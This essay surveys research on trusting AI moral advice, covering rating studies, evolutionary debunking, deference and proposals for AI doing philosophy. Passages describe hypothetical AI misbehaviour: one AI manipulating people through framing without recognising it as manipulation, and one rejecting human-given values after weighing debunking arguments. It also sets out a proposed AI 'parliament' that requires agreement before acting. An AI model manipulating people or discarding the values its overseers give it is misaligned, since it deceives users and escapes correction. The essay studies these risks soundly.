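People often prefer an AI's answer to a moral question over a human's when they don't know an AI wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short answers about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one answer in each pair, and the other was among the best from a class of philosophy undergraduates.

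On average, participants agreed with GPT-4's answer in about two more pairs than with the student's. They also found it more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous, though not more compassionate. The overall preference was strong (r = 0.64, where 0.5 counts as large). Only seven people had suspected an AI. When the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written half of the answers, 80% of participants identified its answer more than half the time. But the researchers didn't ask for new ratings, so the study can't show whether knowing the source changed anybody's opinion. At the end, participants said they would be fairly unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice (2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5).

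An expert ethicist is a harder comparison for an AI than undergraduates are. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* reports that Americans also rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes a similar comparison in which the judges included four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics. Neither group of judges knew the sources, and the second group rated the advice highly overall.

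Researchers can isolate the effect of a label only by varying it independently of who wrote the text. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with 500 people, though it tested empathic advice instead of moral verdicts. AI-written advice scored 4.05 for quality and human-written advice 3.46, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 and advice labelled as AI 3.60, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The AI label lowered ratings about half as much as AI authorship raised them.

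*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found a similar conflict in moral dilemmas. In its main experiments, 153 people read justifications written by humans and by older models from the GPT-3.5 family, and guessed who had written each. In the most troubling dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the AI's answers, by 0.49 standard deviations. Yet in every type of scenario they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, by 0.31 to 0.67 standard deviations. They may have disagreed with an answer first and then guessed that an AI wrote it, as someone who dislikes a cold calculation about lives might.

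How people rate an adviser can also differ from what they do with the advice. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* (University of Kent) reports four studies, with 2,604 participants in total, that found a significant aversion to AI moral advisers compared with human ones. However, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that this aversion made little difference to whether people changed their answers.

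In one experiment, 189 British participants received advice on six everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants thought it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Answers were about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, after selfish advice than after altruistic advice, and the label made no significant difference. People still rated the philosopher as more reliable. The comparison between labels had a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that advice was equally persuasive under both labels. Wolff, in a doctoral dissertation, also found that human and AI advice had comparable influence across nine dilemmas about sacrificing lives.

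In the second experiment, 490 people first consulted an AI that gave some of them sensible advice and others nonsense. For example, it told one participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. People noticed the difference, but the AI's later advice on a dilemma changed answers about equally in both groups.

The third experiment varied the reasons. An AI recommended selling the laptop online, and 663 people saw the recommendation with good reasons, with no reasons, or with absurd ones about sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selling online, and advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) likewise found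 that reasons added nothing, whether people thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human, and suggested that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. The published version, *Justification optional*, gives the sample as 1,269.

People therefore seem to consider where advice came from when they rate an adviser, but mostly ignore it when they change their minds. They don't appear to study the content closely either. Landes and his co-authors think people follow a recommendation if it looks good enough and contains nothing obviously wrong.

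The surgeon can't tell from this how much weight she should give the source. When reviewers overrated AI research ideas, other researchers exposed the mistake by carrying the ideas out, but nobody can test a moral answer that way. A reader who rates an answer lower because of its AI label may be prejudiced or sensibly allowing for the AI's unknown aims. Without knowing which answers were right, researchers can't say whether a discount of 0.26 standard deviations is too large or too small.

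### Beliefs with the wrong kind of cause

Philosophers have a more principled way to discount a moral belief because of its origin. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce it with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The trees might still be native to Australia, but you no longer have a good reason to think so. You conclude only that your belief is unjustified, not that it is false, so you don't commit the genetic fallacy.

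An evolutionary debunking argument applies the same reasoning to morality. Its premises are that natural selection shaped our values and that natural selection doesn't track moral truth. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not they had a duty to care for them. If both premises are right, the fact that we hold these values is no evidence that they are correct.

A debunker claims that the belief was equally likely to arise whether or not it was true. Suppose the surgeon thinks there is a 20% chance that the tests are wrong, and the AI says they are. If the AI gives the right verdict on such questions 80% of the time, whichever verdict is right, its answer multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and she should move to 50%. If its training would have produced the same answer in either case, the ratio is 1 and the answer alone should leave her at 20%, though she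 still has the AI's arguments to consider.

Some debunking arguments target only particular values. Jaquet argues that people's preference for their own species is unjustified because it comes from tribal tendencies. His argument threatens the surgeon's belief more than the AI's. Other arguments target all moral beliefs, including the AI's premise that equal suffering matters equally. Dale and Saad think these sweeping arguments are arguably the least plausible. Some critics object that the same reasoning would also discredit beliefs outside morality.

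Another response is that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. The history of etiquette doesn't debunk its rules, because our attitudes settle what the rules are. Sharon Street, who made one of the best-known evolutionary arguments, takes a view of this kind about morality. Dale and Saad reply that this doesn't remove the problem. If the correct moral views are those people would reach after full reflection, and people would then drop a belief on learning how it evolved, its evolutionary history still counts against it.

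### Does training on approval debunk an AI?

The AI's moral views have a more recent cause, which is its training. It first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and then its developers rewarded answers that people approved of. If those people had approved of different moral views, it would probably have learned those instead. A debunker could say that this training undermines the AI's moral views in the same way that learning a pill gave you a belief would undermine that belief.

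But approval might carry information about morality, if the people who gave it were any good at judging moral questions:

moral truth → raters' judgement → raters' approval → AI's answer

If evolution made people's moral beliefs unreliable, the beliefs of an AI trained on their approval have the same problem. If people's moral beliefs are reliable, the AI inherits some of that reliability, but not all of it, because people also approve of answers that flatter them or merely sound wise. Children learn much of their morality through approval too, and few people would call a man's belief that cruelty is wrong unjustified just because his parents praised him for kindness. So training on approval doesn't by itself debunk the AI's moral beliefs.

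If the AI learned its opposition to animal testing from its raters, the surgeon shouldn't count its agreement as independent support for that view. She would learn something from finding out what the raters thought, because an answer most of them would have disliked is harder to explain as an attempt to please them. Unlike a person's upbringing, an AI's training can be repeated, so developers could train the same model with raters from several countries and see whether its verdict on pigs changes. A change would mean that the original verdict mostly reflects the choice of raters. If the verdict stays the same, it could still come from something all the versions share, such as the text they learned from.

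AIs could make these arguments about themselves. Dale and Saad warn that an AI trained to take debunking seriously might question any attempt to give it human values, since it would know that evolved and imperfectly rational humans had selected them. They point out that parents, political movements and religions sometimes fail in the same way, when the people they teach come to think that they know better or were influenced unfairly. Hiding the arguments from an AI probably wouldn't work, because a capable one might notice the gap and infer that somebody feared the arguments were good. Training it to accept only some of them could go wrong too, because an AI that learns to discard tribal values might also stop valuing friends and family.

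The researchers prefer an AI that changes its values too little to one that changes them too much, because people can correct the first mistake later but might not survive the second. They also suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks that acts only when most or all members agree. In one proposed test, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong even if they have the best results) and a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers show the copies fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing somebody for a slightly larger budget. If the rules require unanimity, one vote against blocks the killing. The protection is weaker if all three share the same flaw, as copies of one model might.

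### Taking a moral claim on trust

Suppose the surgeon somehow learns that the AI is right about nine moral questions in ten. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that something would still be missing if the surgeon simply took its word. Landes and colleagues, who draw on Hills's work, give the example of believing that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. That seems odd, although few people would object to accepting a physicist's word about the phases of matter.

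Hills argues that morality calls for understanding as well as true belief. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what follows in a new case. A surgeon who only defers to the AI would know that the valve tests are wrong, but not whether it is also wrong to run tests on fish or to give a pig's kidney to a dying patient. She would have to ask the AI each time, and she couldn't explain to her colleagues why they should stop the tests.

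This objection applies however reliable the AI is. If an infallible oracle confirmed the verdict, the surgeon could stop asking how the AI had reached it, but on Hills's view she should still care how she came to accept it herself.

Defenders of deference put more weight on the results. Some ethicists would prefer to leave moral decisions to an agent that makes them better than people do. The pigs gain nothing from the surgeon's understanding, and they suffer if she continues the tests until she has worked out the reasons for herself. Similarly, parents vaccinate their children without first understanding immunology.

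She can partly satisfy both sides by pausing the tests now and continuing to think about the reasons. But the case for deferring to the AI depends on whether she has good reason to believe it judges such questions better than she does. If it doesn't, patients may die for lack of a tested valve. The AI has no record on moral questions comparable to the trials a doctor can cite when recommending a vaccine.

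Landes and colleagues recommend that people weigh an AI's reasons by their own judgement. They argue that it then doesn't matter whether the AI cares about the truth, because even an untrustworthy source can offer a good reason. That seems right about each individual reason. But if the AI selected its reasons to persuade the surgeon, she also needs to know what it left out, so the source still matters. She could ask it, or a different AI, for the best case in favour of the tests.

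### Reflection that people would endorse

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the question about pigs has a right answer, which the AI might know better than the surgeon, but Carlsmith is not sure there is one. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he describes philosophy partly as a way to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. People start with general principles and judgements about familiar cases, and revise each to fit the other until they reach what philosophers call a "reflective equilibrium". Someone who has always eaten meat may decide this way that eating it is wrong.

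Different people could follow this method carefully and reach different verdicts about pigs, and there may be no objective fact about whose is correct. People might still want an AI to extend their concepts the way they would, though they may find this preference hard to spell out. Carlsmith therefore calls for "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He accepts that people might endorse different kinds. He treats "whose philosophy?" as part of the general question of whom an AI should be aligned with, and doesn't try to settle it.

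If Carlsmith is right, how an AI reached its verdict could matter to the surgeon in a different way. When a question has an answer that doesn't depend on people, the way the AI reflected is evidence about whether it found that answer. When there is no such answer, the verdict may be acceptable partly because it came from reflection that people endorse, just as a contract is binding partly because it was signed freely.

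Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be able to do human-like philosophy, since a superintelligence would know how humans reason. He worries more about whether they would be disposed to do it. Conceptual research is generally hard to evaluate, and he thinks ethics may be harder still. Researchers can grade a forecasting method on short-term predictions, but no later observation settles an ethical question. They can learn what people eventually agree on, but agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

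He doesn't think every philosophical mistake is a disaster. People disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and they also make serious moral mistakes that later generations correct. His main example of a dangerous mistake is about manipulation. Suppose the AI knows that the surgeon will approve of the tests if it describes them one way and reject them if it describes them another way. It can't simply ask her which description is fair, because it would have to choose how to word that question too. A superintelligent AI would face such choices constantly, often in situations too complicated to explain to anybody. If its idea of manipulation differed from ours, it could control people without seeing itself as doing so.

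To prepare for this, Carlsmith suggests training AIs on examples of good philosophical reasoning, particularly by people facing a real decision. Researchers could also let AIs reflect on their values in a contained setting, observe which values they end up with, and inspect the models' internals to check how they are reasoning. He would first use AIs for work that doesn't require such exact agreement with human thinking, and have them help with the rest. But he worries that the problem of manipulation can't be postponed, because the AIs that help with this research may already be able to manipulate the researchers.

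### Testing a method on cases people already know

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), published with the research organisation Forethought, the blogger estimates a chance of about 60% that AIs could in principle find the correct answers to important moral questions. Even if they don't, Bentham's Bulldog expects them to come closer than humans.

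In one argument, Bentham's Bulldog starts from the same fact as the debunkers, that evolution didn't select people for solving philosophical puzzles, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Evolution still gave people a general ability to reason, which they have used to learn, for instance, that some once-popular theories are false. Developers would be aiming more directly at good philosophy, so they should do better than evolution did. A debunker could reply that rejecting a theory that contradicts itself is easier than finding correct moral starting points. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reflection might only make an AI's views more consistent.

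The essay details two plans. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers agree with them. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each grader can recognise philosophy better than its own, and a reader on Forethought's site asked why anyone should believe it can. The grading may also not favour any one conclusion, since a perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian could reason equally well and still disagree about how pigs should be treated.

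The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason differently. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple general principles. The developers would find out which AI does best on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust that AI on philosophy.

Two AIs could forecast equally well even if one starts from the intuition that suffering matters equally in any species and the other from the intuition that humans matter more. No forecast about the weather or an election depends on that difference, so a forecasting test can't be used to choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that an AI may need the right initial intuitions, but hopes that a superintelligence would at least be free of common human biases.

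The blogger also suggests trusting AIs when very different methods lead them to the same answer. Suppose five AIs each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and all five call the tests wrong. If their errors are independent and the surgeon began at even odds, she should be almost 99% confident. If all five learned the answer from the same texts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one AI's answer, and she should be 70% confident. Today's leading models learn from much the same writing, so their agreement is probably closer to the second case.

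One reader questions the assumption that philosophy is mainly a matter of thinking. People are confident that stars still exist after they pass beyond the observable universe, though nobody can check. The reader attributes this confidence to well-tested physics and thinks moral progress also comes mostly from experience of the world. If so, an AI that only thinks faster might not get much further with ethics.

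Another reader doubted that the best method for checkable questions would also be best for uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should also test the AIs on philosophical cases where people are confident of the answer. The reader considered this an improvement but not enough, because people can also ask whether an AI's ways of reasoning are plausible in themselves, and they need some method for deciding which answers to mark as right.

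A developer might test the surgeon's AI on 200 such cases. If the list includes the claim that life-saving tests on pigs are acceptable, the AI loses a mark for the answer the surgeon wants to evaluate. If the developer leaves that claim out as too controversial, an AI that accepts the tests and one that rejects them could both score 200. Many Europeans in 1700 would have listed the claim that slavery is permissible, and an AI that objected to slavery would have lost a mark.
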